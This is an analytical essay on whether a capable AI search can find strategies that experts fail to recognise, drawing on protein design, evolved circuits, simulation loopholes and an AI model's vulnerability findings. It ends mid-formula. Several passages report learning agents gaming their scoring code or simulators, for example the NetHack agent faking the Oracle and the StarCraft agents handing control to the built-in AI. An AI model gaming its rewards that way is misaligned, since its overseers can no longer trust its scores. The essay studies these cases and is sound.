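1. The designers chose a target, in this case a patch on the surface of GDF15, and marked five of its amino acids as points the binder should touch. For an enzyme, designers instead specify how a few amino acids should sit around the transition state.
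2. A program called RFdiffusion generated backbones, which are paths for the chain to follow through space. RFdiffusion learnt from known protein structures to which its developers had added random noise. It starts from noise and removes it step by step until a plausible backbone remains. The GDF15 team generated 1,728 backbones, each 50 to 90 amino acids long.
3. For each backbone, the designers used software to choose three sequences of amino acids likely to fold into it. This gave about 5,180 sequences.
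4. They ran these through AlphaFold2, a program that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. They kept a design only if the program was confident about its shape and its fit to the target, and if a separate energy calculation indicated tight binding. About one in ten passed, 539 in all.
5. They picked the five best for the laboratory. At this stage, researchers usually order a synthetic gene for each design, put it into bacteria that then produce the protein, and measure what the protein does.

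Every backbone from RFdiffusion was a bundle of one to five helices, and all five finalists had three helices. An observer who knew the program's earlier work could have predicted the general shape quite confidently, but not the sequence. For someone guessing each amino acid at random, the surprisal of a 70-amino-acid sequence is 302 bits. Much of that surprisal is unimportant, because a huge number of other sequences would probably have worked as well, just as a chess position may have several equally good moves.

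### How often the designs work

Early designers fitted new active sites into natural proteins. Smith and Chica explain in *Protein engineering* that the resulting enzymes worked, but only modestly. Binders were also hard to design. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association Revealed by De Novo SARS-CoV‑2* reports earlier success rates generally below 1% or 0.01%, depending on the target.

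Binder design has since become much more reliable. BindCraft adjusts a protein sequence until AlphaFold2 predicts a structure that will bind to the target. *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 10% to 100% for different targets, and Princeton University lecture slides of the same title (2026) give the overall rate as 46%. One BindCraft binder blocked part of the reaction between a birch pollen allergen and antibodies from allergic patients. *BoltzGen* describes a newer program that produced strong binders for six of nine unfamiliar targets, with at most 15 designs tested for each.

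These rates still vary greatly between targets. Other researchers used BindCraft to design peptides, which are very short chains, and found binders for two cancer-related proteins but none for a pair of proteins that restrain the immune system, according to *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides*.

Enzymes and fluorescent proteins are a harder test, because binding to another molecule is not enough to make them work. Braun, Tripp and colleagues (*Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding*, 2025) designed retro-aldolases, enzymes that split a test molecule called methodol in two. Listov, Vos and colleagues (*Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes*, 2025) designed enzymes for the Kemp elimination, a reaction that no natural enzyme is known to have evolved to catalyze. Chen, Wu and colleagues (*Computational design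 of metalloproteases*, 2026) designed enzymes that use a zinc atom to cut the bonds between amino acids, with possible uses in medicine and in breaking down pollutants. Hayes and colleagues (*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, 2025) used ESM3, a model trained on natural proteins, to design relatives of the green fluorescent protein that makes some jellyfish glow.

| Designed protein | Designs in the first test | Share that worked at all | Distance from natural proteins |
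|---|---|---|---|
| Retro-aldolases | 35 | 91% | No similar natural sequence found |
| Kemp eliminases | 73 | 4% | At most 41–59% of amino acids match any natural protein |
| Metalloproteases | 135 | 36% | Designed from scratch |
| Fluorescent proteins | 88 | about 19% | 58% match for the final protein, made in a second round |

The count for the fluorescent proteins comes from *Multimodal diffusion for joint design of protein sequence and structure*, which also reports that the design chosen for the second round was about 50 times dimmer than natural fluorescent proteins. A designed enzyme can also count as working while performing poorly. Among the retro-aldolases, 22 sped up the reaction no more than one well-placed amino acid could, and only seven did better.

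One molecule of the fastest designed retro-aldolase, RAD35, splits a molecule of methodol about every 28 seconds. Without an enzyme, half of a sample of methodol would take more than three years to split. The best designed Kemp eliminase converts 30 molecules a second, a typical rate for a natural enzyme.

All four teams started with a good deal of knowledge. Braun and colleagues copied their active site from an enzyme that others had improved in the laboratory, and chemists had studied the Kemp elimination for decades. The review *Bridging Algorithms and Biocatalysis* warns that design currently works best for very well characterised enzymes. Success rates for an unfamiliar reaction would probably be lower.

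### What experts could recognise and explain

A chemist who saw only the sequence of RAD35 would almost certainly be unable to tell that it splits methodol. Biologists usually identify an unfamiliar protein by searching databases for its relatives, but that search found none for RAD35 and the other retro-aldolases. For the Kemp eliminases, it would find a family of natural enzymes that carry out a different reaction, so the chemist might guess the wrong function.

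These designs are therefore unrecognised strategies by the definition used so far. But unlike the medieval observer, the chemist knows the physics that makes the molecule work and lacks only the ability to calculate its effects, much as someone who understands multiplication can't multiply two fifty-digit numbers at a glance.

A structure predictor helps with part of that calculation. Braun and colleagues used X-rays to determine the structures of four retro-aldolases, and the backbones deviated from the designs by at most 1.2 ångströms, less than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. Stability was also fairly predictable. A simple formula based on four computed features had a correlation of 0.8 with how well the designs withstood a chemical that unfolds proteins, though the team fitted the formula to the same proteins.

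Speed was much harder to predict. Braun and colleagues found that their computed ranking of the enzymes barely correlated with measured activity. If the ranking was useless, someone trying to pick the seven fast enzymes out of the 35 would have had about a one in 6.7 million chance of getting them all right. Baker Lab's *Computational design of serine hydrolases* reports a similar problem with another type of enzyme. Structures matched the designs to within an ångström, but only some of the more than 300 proteins tested had a working active site.

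The weak correlation somewhat understates what the predictor can do, because Braun and colleagues tested only designs that it had already rated highly. A measure that separates good designs from terrible ones may be unable to rank the good ones. The researchers also inspected the best designs themselves and discarded those whose pocket seemed closed to the molecule it had to hold. An expert with a predicted structure can recognise some failures in advance, and can often expect at least a little activity from the remaining designs.

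Better tools should improve these forecasts. Braun and colleagues used the newer AlphaFold3 to model each of their enzymes together with methodol, and a score based on a few distances between atoms had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the enzymes' speed. They found this score after seeing the results, so it still needs testing on new designs. But *Modeling protein-small molecule conformational ensembles with PLACER* reports that a program that checks how precisely an active site holds its position has already raised success rates considerably for two kinds of enzyme.

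Even after testing an enzyme they designed, researchers can explain only part of how it works. To find out which amino acids matter, they replace them one at a time. When Listov and colleagues replaced the amino acid that was supposed to start the Kemp elimination, the enzyme stopped working completely, which confirmed that part of the design. In one retro-aldolase, Braun and colleagues found that one amino acid was in the wrong position and that its job was being done by another, which they had not meant to take part in the reaction.

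The researchers could not fully explain why two other retro-aldolases were so slow. X-ray structures showed that the active sites matched the designs almost exactly, yet these enzymes were more than 100,000 times slower than the enzyme whose active site they copied. Simulations suggested that the copied sites moved around too much, but the amount of movement did not predict which designs were slow.

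A long investigation can explain more. *Interplay of stability and dynamics* (Bhattacharya, Adornato and colleagues, 2026) traced how a designed enzyme improved over two rounds of directed evolution, in which researchers make many mutants, keep the best and repeat. Most of the evolved protein became more rigid when it held a molecule resembling the transition state. One helix near the entrance to the active site became more flexible, which increased the enzyme's activity. The team concluded that the whole protein contributes to the reaction, so a list of the amino acids in the active site cannot be a complete explanation.

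### New molecules and new principles

A protein can have a new sequence and still work in a familiar way, as the final fluorescent protein from ESM3 does. Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers' own account, compares the protein's distance from its closest known relative to 500 million years of evolution. That figure is based on how fast the sequences of natural fluorescent proteins diverge, so it is a poor guide to how surprised a biologist should be. Hayes and colleagues had given ESM3 the amino acids that form the light-emitting part of the natural protein, and the new one glows by the same chemistry.

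A surprising principle is one that changes what experts think will work in other molecules. Listov and colleagues found one while checking their best Kemp eliminase. For about two decades, designers had put an amino acid with a flat ring next to the reacting molecule, because they thought the ring was important for holding that molecule. Listov and colleagues had also required such an amino acid throughout their design process. When they replaced it with leucine, which has no ring, the enzyme became about ten times as efficient.

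The team's energy calculations had rated the two versions as similar, so they did not predict the difference. The team attributes it to leucine hardly moving when the molecule arrives, while the ring has to turn. This is plausible but rests on computer models of the two versions. The result also fitted chemistry from the 1970s, which had shown that weak, general attractions between molecules could be enough to speed up this kind of reaction. Experts knew the relevant science but, much like Go players before AlphaGo, had never tested the convention.

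Directed evolution has overturned designers' ideas too. Chemists designed the ancestor of Braun and colleagues' retro-aldolases with several amino acids that were meant to work together, but later tests showed that only one contributed much. Over many rounds of mutation and selection, the enzyme acquired a different set of four cooperating amino acids that no one had planned. After chemists worked out what the four did, Braun and colleagues built them into entirely new proteins.

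Most of what is new in the recent designs is the molecules themselves. In both cases where a principle changed, experts understood the new idea well enough to use it or propose a reason for it, and neither required a new law of physics. Protein design is therefore good evidence that a search can find molecules no expert would recognise, but little evidence about strategies that depend on unknown laws.

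### What unknown causes make possible

The historical argument for expecting unrecognisable strategies is that experts have often been wrong about which causes exist. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued that the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years, because no known source of energy could have kept it hot for longer. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old. Thomson was right to rely on the conservation of energy, but he did not know about nuclear fusion. Although he allowed for an unknown source of energy, he could not have recognised a design for a fusion reactor.

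This is a good reason for humility about physics in general, but a weaker one about proteins. Fusion takes place under conditions that nobody had studied in 1862. Proteins work in water at moderate temperatures, where chemists have done so many experiments that they would probably have noticed the effects of any other fundamental force that mattered there.

Unmapped pathways are a stronger reason to expect surprises in biology. In 2010, researchers in Japan identified the protein through which thalidomide acts. Doctors had by then used the drug against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, for about a decade. Even people who knew its exact structure could not explain why it worked, because they did not know what it bound to inside the cell. A mind that had mapped more of these pathways could propose treatments that today's experts would have no reason to expect to work.

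The same unknowns affect designed binders. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* studies binders for a protein that is plentiful on myeloma cells. Researchers build these binders into receptors on immune cells, which can then find and attack the cancer. For this to work, the binder must stick to its target, the immune cell must produce the receptor and carry it to the cell's surface, and the receptor must not activate the cell when no cancer is present. A structure predictor that models only the binder and its target leaves out most of these requirements.

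### What known laws rule out

Ordinary chemistry cannot turn lead into gold because chemical reactions rearrange electrons and leave the nuclei of atoms unchanged. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79. Physicists at particle colliders, however, have turned tiny amounts of lead into gold by knocking protons out. The law rules out this outcome only for someone limited to chemistry, so an observer who relies on it has to be sure that the limit applies.

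Thermodynamics gives protein designers similar guarantees. An enzyme makes a reaction faster in both directions and cannot change the proportions in which the reaction finally settles. If E₁ is the enzyme's efficiency in the forward direction and E₂ its efficiency in reverse, then

E₁ / E₂ = K

where K is the reaction's equilibrium constant, which is the same with or without the enzyme. Braun and colleagues' retro-aldolases split methodol, and the team also used them to join the two pieces together again. If someone offers a sequence for an enzyme that, with no other source of energy, drives a reaction beyond its equilibrium, a chemist can reject the claim without reading the sequence.

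Enzymes also have a known speed limit, because an enzyme can't act on a molecule before the two meet. They meet through random motion in water, which limits an enzyme's efficiency to roughly 10^8 to 10^9 M⁻¹s⁻¹. The best Kemp eliminase has an efficiency of 123,000 M⁻¹s⁻¹, so a perfect one would be about a thousand to ten thousand times as efficient. Draws may impose a similar limit on chess ratings.

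Laws like these rule out some outcomes for every strategy, but they seldom show which strategies will achieve the outcomes that remain possible. The equilibrium rule applies equally to RAD35 and to a retro-aldolase that hardly works. An expert can therefore be certain about some outcomes and still be unable to judge almost any particular sequence.

### Why a stronger mind still needs a laboratory

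More intelligence helps most where the laws are known and the difficulty is computing their consequences. A stronger mind could find better approximations and reject bad designs that a human team would have spent months testing. It could also learn more from old data, as AlphaFold2 did when it used decades of measurements to learn to predict protein structures better than any biologist had.

Even a perfect reasoner cannot work out a fact that the available data do not determine. If two accounts of a cell fit every existing measurement but predict different effects from a new protein, the reasoner has to run an experiment to choose between them. That experiment may also provide little information. A test that shows only whether each of 35 enzyme designs works provides at most 35 bits, however intelligent the reader. Measuring each enzyme's speed provides more.

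Better design has already replaced much laboratory work. Braun and colleagues also designed enzymes for the Morita–Baylis–Hillman reaction, which joins two small molecules. The best came from a batch of 45 designs and was 1.5 times as fast as an enzyme that other researchers had evolved by testing 13,590 bacterial clones over eight rounds. But its active site was copied from a later descendant of that evolved enzyme, so the new design depended on those eight rounds and on further ones after them. It was also 45 times slower than a close relative of that descendant.

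Leading researchers still combine computational design with directed evolution. In *Design-Evolution Synergy Enables New-to-Nature Enzyme Chemistry*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both to make enzymes that build ring-shaped molecules useful in drugs.

The laboratory steps take time and money no matter who planned them. A computer can propose sequences almost without limit, but someone has to make a gene for each one tested, and *Scalable and cost-efficient custom gene library assembly from oligopools* identifies that cost as a bottleneck. In Braun and colleagues' first test, the bacteria grew overnight and then for another 24 hours before the team could extract the proteins. A later test of how many molecules each enzyme could process ran for 48 hours.

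Suppose a round of design takes one week of thinking and three weeks of making and testing molecules. A mind that did the thinking instantly would shorten the round from four weeks to three. To go much faster, it would need fewer rounds, more tests in parallel or quicker laboratory methods. It could probably achieve some of each, but parallel tests help less when the choice of each experiment depends on the previous result. A medicine's effects on patients may also take years to appear.

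These delays also help an observer who has access to the laboratory. A chess program can search millions of positions before anyone sees its move, but a mind that has to test its proteins must order genes and take measurements along the way. The observer can see which designs it is pursuing and whether they work, even if the observer can't explain why.

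## Unintended interactions in software and cybersecurity

Unlike the natural laws that protein designers work with, software is made entirely by people and their tools, yet it still surprises its authors. Software designers check that a system behaves properly in the uses they have in mind, but it will also do something in every other situation it can get into, and nobody has chosen what. The behaviour they intended is therefore a small part of what the system permits.

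Suppose a system has ten components, each of which can be in ten states. The system then has 10^10 possible states. A tester who checks a thousand of these every second would need about 116 days to check them all. With eleven components, it would take more than three years, and with twenty, about three billion years.

If the components never affected one another, the tester could check each of them alone, and 100 checks would be enough. Testing is difficult because components interact, and a failure is harder to find the more components it involves. If a failure needs two components to be in particular states, one random test in 100 will trigger it. If it needs eight, only one in 100 million will. The failures that remain after ordinary testing are therefore the ones that need many components to be in particular states.

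### Circuits that used stray physical effects

Engineers keep complicated systems manageable by limiting how the parts can affect one another. Thompson (1996) explains in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* that they divide a circuit into parts they can understand separately, restrict the interactions between those parts, and repeat this at each larger scale. Thompson wanted to see what a search would find without such restrictions.

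He used a chip whose circuitry a computer can rearrange, and gave the search a corner of it with 100 cells. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which neighbours it was connected to, so there were about 10^542 possible settings. The circuit had to tell apart two tones, of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. It had no clock, and each cell reacts about 100,000 times faster than the waves it had to time. Many people thought the task was impossible. The search went like this:

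1. A program generated 50 random settings.
2. It loaded each one onto the real chip, fed in ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the setting by how much the average output differed between the two tones.
3. It kept the best setting unchanged and made 49 new ones by combining and slightly altering the better settings.
4. It repeated this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

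After about 4,100 generations the circuit worked perfectly. Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which mattered. Only 32 did, and a few of those had no connection through which they could influence the output. He suggests that they acted through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic effects on neighbouring cells. Conventional designers try to prevent such effects, so the usual circuit diagram leaves them out.

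Engineers who later probed the circuit found that it appeared completely inactive during a pulse of the tone, yet responded correctly to the pulse's length within 200 billionths of a second of its end. They could not identify what physical property of the chip stored that information. The circuit is one of the few well-documented unexplained strategies, and the search that produced it used no knowledge of electronics.

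Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a similar experiment, in which a search had to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, out of ten transistors and no capacitors. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, because they picked up radio waves from computers in the laboratory and amplified them, using the circuit board's wiring as an aerial. Yudkowsky's extreme example of a rich domain is a machine that makes its own transistors act as a radio, and this blind search had already built the receiving half of one.

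Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced this result, because its author has to decide in advance which physical influences to include. An experimenter who had not thought of radio waves would have left them out.

### Loopholes in simulated worlds

Simulations also have unintended interactions, because the code may permit something its author never meant. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results from artificial evolution, many of which involve such loopholes.

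Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim. His simulator calculated their motion in small steps, which was accurate enough at normal speeds. Some creatures twitched small body parts so fast that the errors built up and pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. Some of the evolved programs created a force too large for the computer to store. The simulator recorded that force as zero and gave those programs a perfect score for a gentle landing.

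In a 1997 student competition, programs played a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, where five in a row wins. One evolved program won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. Nobody could have foreseen this from the rules of the game, because the outcome also depended on the opponents' computers, which the program could affect even though it could only choose squares.

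More recent learning programs do the same. Dharna and colleagues describe a game of hide-and-seek in which the seekers learnt to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let them push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground. In a StarCraft combat task, teams of learning agents left the area in which they controlled their units, and the game's built-in AI took over and won the battles for them.

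Fixing one loophole often reveals another. A group of physicists asked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

A stronger search may also find loopholes that weaker ones missed. In a task based on the dungeon game NetHack, an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. One agent succeeded 40% of the time without leaving the first level. It ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters look like random characters, and waited until one looked like the Oracle. The scoring code did not distinguish that monster from the real Oracle. Earlier programs had attempted the same task without finding this loophole. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers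 guessed their agent explored more deeply because a language model had helped to define its rewards. Even as a guess, this is a reason not to trust a domain merely because weaker agents have behaved well in it.

Unlike Thompson's circuit, nearly all of these loopholes were easy to explain once someone looked at what the program was doing. People had not foreseen them, and often noticed them only because a score was suspiciously good.

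### Real-world chess and the thrown pebble

Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* extends the point from simulators to nearly everything. Yudkowsky's reason is that most things in the real world are entangled with many others. In a real game of chess, a player can choose moves that exploit the opponent's weaknesses, annoy them, bribe them with candy, drug them, switch the pieces when they look away, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. The player can also achieve the purpose of winning in an entirely different way.

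Tournament organisers would expect most of these ideas, and they hire referees partly because of them. The harder problem is that the list has no natural end, so an observer cannot tell when it is complete.

An interaction is also useful only if an agent can control it. Yudkowsky's example of an uncontrollable interaction is the gravitational effect on the Moon of throwing a pebble on Earth, which is real but which no agent could use to steer anything. A 100-gram pebble accelerates the Moon by about 5 × 10^−29 metres per second squared. In a year, that would move a Moon starting from rest by a distance thousands of times smaller than an atom. Throwing the pebble ten metres changes this pull by at most one part in about 20 million.

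An agent must also be able to learn which of its actions produce which effects, either from a good enough theory or by trying them. Thompson's search could use effects that nobody had written into a model because it tested every setting on the actual chip. But a strategy that depends on conditions the agent cannot control may fail when those conditions change. Thompson's final circuit worked only across a temperature range of about ten degrees, the range it had been exposed to during the search. Some of Bird and Layzell's oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

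Yudkowsky also makes an exception for agents with very few options, such as a machine that can only report whether a statement follows from the standard axioms of set theory. By the same reasoning, an organiser could make real-world chess safer by accepting moves only over a computer network, which would rule out candy and drugs. But the tic-tac-toe program was also limited to sending moves, and one move crashed its opponents. Limiting an agent's actions makes it predictable only if the receiving system handles every permitted action as its designers intended.

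These cases make it plausible that most complicated domains contain usable interactions that their designers missed. They do not establish this of "almost all" such domains, because Lehman et al. and Dharna et al. both chose their cases for being surprising. Computer security is a better test because skilled people have searched the same programs for decades, and some of the results include the number of attempts.

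### Claude Mythos Preview

A vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone do what a system is supposed to forbid, and an exploit is a program that takes advantage of it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it released only to selected organisations because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

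The researchers gave the model a program's source code on an isolated computer and a prompt, about a paragraph long, asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. Many copies worked at once, each starting from a different file, and another copy screened their reports.

The oldest flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The flaw combined several things that were harmless separately. The code checked only one end of a range of numbers, which normally made no difference. Another piece of code could fail only if a number was both below one value and above a larger one. Computer arithmetic can meet this seemingly impossible condition because numbers can wrap round at extreme values, like a car's mileage counter, and the missing check let such values in. An outsider could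 use this combination to crash the machine.

A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, shows why ordinary testing misses some flaws. Researchers had tested FFmpeg with millions of randomly generated files, but the flaw appears only if a single frame has tens of thousands of sections, far more than the handful in ordinary video.

Other flaws survived for simpler reasons. A straightforward one in the operating system FreeBSD had lasted 17 years. Carlini and colleagues suggest that people skip important files because they think "obviously someone would have checked that before". Go professionals had similar habits before AlphaGo, but a model can read every file without choosing which ones to check.

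The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. This is another example of Vingean uncertainty, because someone who knew the model's record could have been fairly confident that it would find a serious flaw in a large operating system but would have had little idea where.

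Many of the flaws were real unintended interactions but gave an attacker little control. In one test, the model tried about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It produced 595 crashes at the two lowest of five severity levels, a handful at the next two, and ten complete takeovers. It also found flaws in Linux that an outsider could trigger over a network, but several thousand scans did not produce a working remote exploit, because Linux has several layers of defence.

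Mythos Preview was much better at gaining control than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues asked both models to exploit flaws in an older version of Firefox. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that limits what a web page can reach, so the exploits were not complete attacks on the browser.

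### The dispute over the results

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, but more than 99% of those were still unpatched, so the company could not describe them. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let others confirm later that it already had them.

The severity of the rest is an extrapolation. Professional reviewers checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them and to within one level in 98%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objects that claims about thousands of flaws rest on these 198 reviews. A random sample of that size would give the 89% a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the sample's size matters less than how it was chosen. Because Anthropic sent its most severe findings for review first,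 the sample was probably not random, and the agreement might be lower among the other reports.

Agreement about severity also doesn't show how often the model raises false alarms. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie point out that Anthropic did not report how often the model flagged sound code. They say that similar models that catch nearly every real bug also report plausible but nonexistent bugs in patched code.

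How much this matters depends on the type of flaw. Most of the published examples involve memory, where a program reads or writes somewhere it shouldn't. A standard tool detects this as it happens, so a report can come with a demonstration. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 reports of this kind from the earlier Opus 4.6, and all of them described real flaws. Logic flaws are harder to check. If a login page admits someone it should refuse, no illegal operation takes place, so detecting the mistake requires information about what the page is for. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview reliably distinguishes intended from actual behaviour, but they acknowledge that they cannot verify its logic findings nearly as well.

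Schneier and Lie add that the security company Aisle reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, public models. This weakens the case that finding them took exceptional ability, but does not refute it, because Aisle knew from Anthropic's account what to look for, and checking a suspected flaw is easier than searching a whole operating system for one.

Better evidence came from Mozilla, which makes Firefox and had to fix what the model found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published later in April, reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) calls 271 "an extraordinary number". An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes.

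SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reported that the official advisory credited Claude with only three of its more than 40 numbered entries, and inferred that many of the 271 vulnerabilities were probably minor. But Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to daily.dev's *Behind the scenes hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of a technical post that Mozilla published in May. Mozilla often groups several internally discovered bugs under one number, which may explain why so few entries credit Claude. A high rating does not mean that anyone has built a working attack, but a maintainer has little reason to exaggerate the flaws in its own product.

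Mozilla's May post, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, says that only months earlier, open-source projects had mostly seen AI-generated bug reports as "unwanted slop". Better models helped to change this, as did a system that made them produce a test case anyone could run.

### Whether a skilled person could have found the same flaws

Mozilla wrote that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found (quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*). David Shipley of Beauceron Security told reporters much the same, saying the model was finding "a lot of stuff that was missed" (reported in Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox*).

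Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, also made the converse claim, that Mozilla had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people can find and the model cannot (quoted by Nick R.J.). If both claims are right, the model and the best researchers can find the same kinds of flaw, but the model finds more of them and finds them faster.

These people know the subject well, but they gave their opinions after seeing the answers. The chess experts in Bilalić and colleagues' study had also seen both checkmates when they overestimated how many players would find the shorter one. "Could have found" may mean that a researcher with the right file would probably notice the flaw within a week, or only that they would understand it when someone pointed it out. The OpenBSD flaw was in public code for 27 years, so any one reader's chance of noticing it must have been small.

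A blind test like the one described earlier could distinguish between these meanings. Researchers would get a fixed amount of time to search each of several files, only some of which contained a flaw the model had found.

### New locations, new combinations and new classes

By far the most common surprise in the published findings is a familiar type of flaw in an unexpected place. The flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD all involve well-known kinds of programming error. An expert can usually recognise such a flaw once someone shows them the code.

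Unexpected combinations of flaws are harder to recognise. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four Linux vulnerabilities to gain complete control from an ordinary user account. None of the flaws would have been enough alone, so an expert who judged them separately could reasonably have rated each as minor. Similarly, in the FreeBSD case, Carlini and colleagues say that from reading the code they might have expected a standard protection to block any attack. The protection didn't apply to that code, which became clear only when the model tried an attack.

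Some combinations were also hard to explain afterwards. Carlini and colleagues spent several days checking and writing up two of the model's Linux exploits, which used flaws that Linux's developers had already fixed. They were very confident that the exploits worked, because they had run them, but less confident that they fully understood them. Linux kernel developers, which they are not, could probably explain more. In contrast, the specialists who studied Thompson's circuit could not explain its timing mechanism.

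Anthropic's and Mozilla's publications from the spring of 2026 show little sign of new classes of flaw. Carlini and colleagues say that the model's techniques were well understood, even though the particular flaws and combinations were new. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), another summary of Mozilla's May post, lists familiar types in its sample of 12 bugs, including timing errors between parts of the browser and mistakes in the component that speeds up web pages' code. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the details of most findings were still secret and people tend to sort unfamiliar things into familiar categories.

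But people have found new classes of flaw without AI. In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that repeatedly reading one row of a common type of memory chip can change data stored in neighbouring rows. Even a proof that a program never touched that data would not have guaranteed that the program couldn't change it. As in Thompson's circuit, components with no connection on the diagram affected each other physically. A stronger mind looking for new classes of flaw might do best where software meets hardware, because the software's rules describe the hardware only approximately.

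### Removing interactions

Unlike Go players, who cannot change the rules of their game, software owners can change their code when a program surprises them. Holley calls Firefox's defects "finite" and says defenders can finally find them all. A program that never changes must have a finite number of defects, but that number may be very large, and widely used programs keep changing.

Designers can also remove a whole class of interactions at once, as with programming languages that prevent most memory errors. Mythos Preview still found a memory flaw in a program written in such a language, because code that controls hardware sometimes has to bypass the language's protections. Carlini and colleagues expect that defences will hold up better if they set a hard limit on what an attacker can do than if they only make an attack tedious, since a model can work through tedious steps quickly.

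Changes to code can add unintended interactions as well as remove them. The oversight behind the FFmpeg flaw dates from 2003 but was harmless until developers reorganised the surrounding code in 2010.

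## Fast, exact checking in mathematics and experiment design

When a test file crashes a program, a security researcher knows that the suspected flaw is real. Mathematicians can now check many proofs just as conclusively. In both fields, people who can test ideas quickly and trust the result can try many bad ideas without losing much time, including ones that no expert would spend a week on.

### The arithmetic of guessing and checking

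Suppose one idea in 10,000 works. Someone who tries n independent ideas will find at least one that works with probability

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

If each try independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% after 100 tries and 99.3% after 50,000. At one second per check, 50,000 checks take about 14 hours. At one day per check, done one after another, they take about 137 years, which is why slow laboratory tests hold back protein designers.

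An expert who gave each of these 50,000 ideas a 1 in 10,000 chance of success would be perfectly calibrated and should expect about five to succeed. Each success would have a surprisal of 13.3 bits, the same as Move 37 had for someone expecting a human move. Fast checking can therefore produce Vingean uncertainty even if the searcher has no great insight, because the observer can be almost sure that the search will succeed without knowing which idea will work.

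This depends on the checker rarely accepting a failure. Of the 50,000 ideas, about five work and 49,995 don't.

| Share of failures the checker wrongly passes | Expected false passes | Share of accepted ideas that work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 0.05 | 99% |

Wrongly rejecting ideas that work does much less harm than accepting ideas that fail. A checker that rejected half of the working ideas would reduce the chance of finding one only from 99.3% to 92%.

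The calculation also assumes that the ideas are independent. Ideas from a single program tend to be similar, and if they all miss the same possibilities, 50,000 of them may do no better than a handful.

### Checking proofs by computer

Mathematics has exact rules and an unlimited supply of possible arguments. A proof can take centuries to find, but each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, so a computer can check it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean as the program mathematicians most often use for this. They write the proof as code, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, reports that a new kernel can check all of Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems, in about 100 seconds.

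Until recently, writing the code was the slow part. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and turning that proof into code took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had turned a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into code in 11 days.

Some results are so short that nobody needs Lean to check them. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on social media and credited Anthropic's model Fable. The conjecture, which dates in its modern form from 1939, concerns rules that move points around using polynomials. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the rule can always be reversed, and so never sends two points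 to the same place. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces Alpöge's post, in which the point (x, y, z) moves to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
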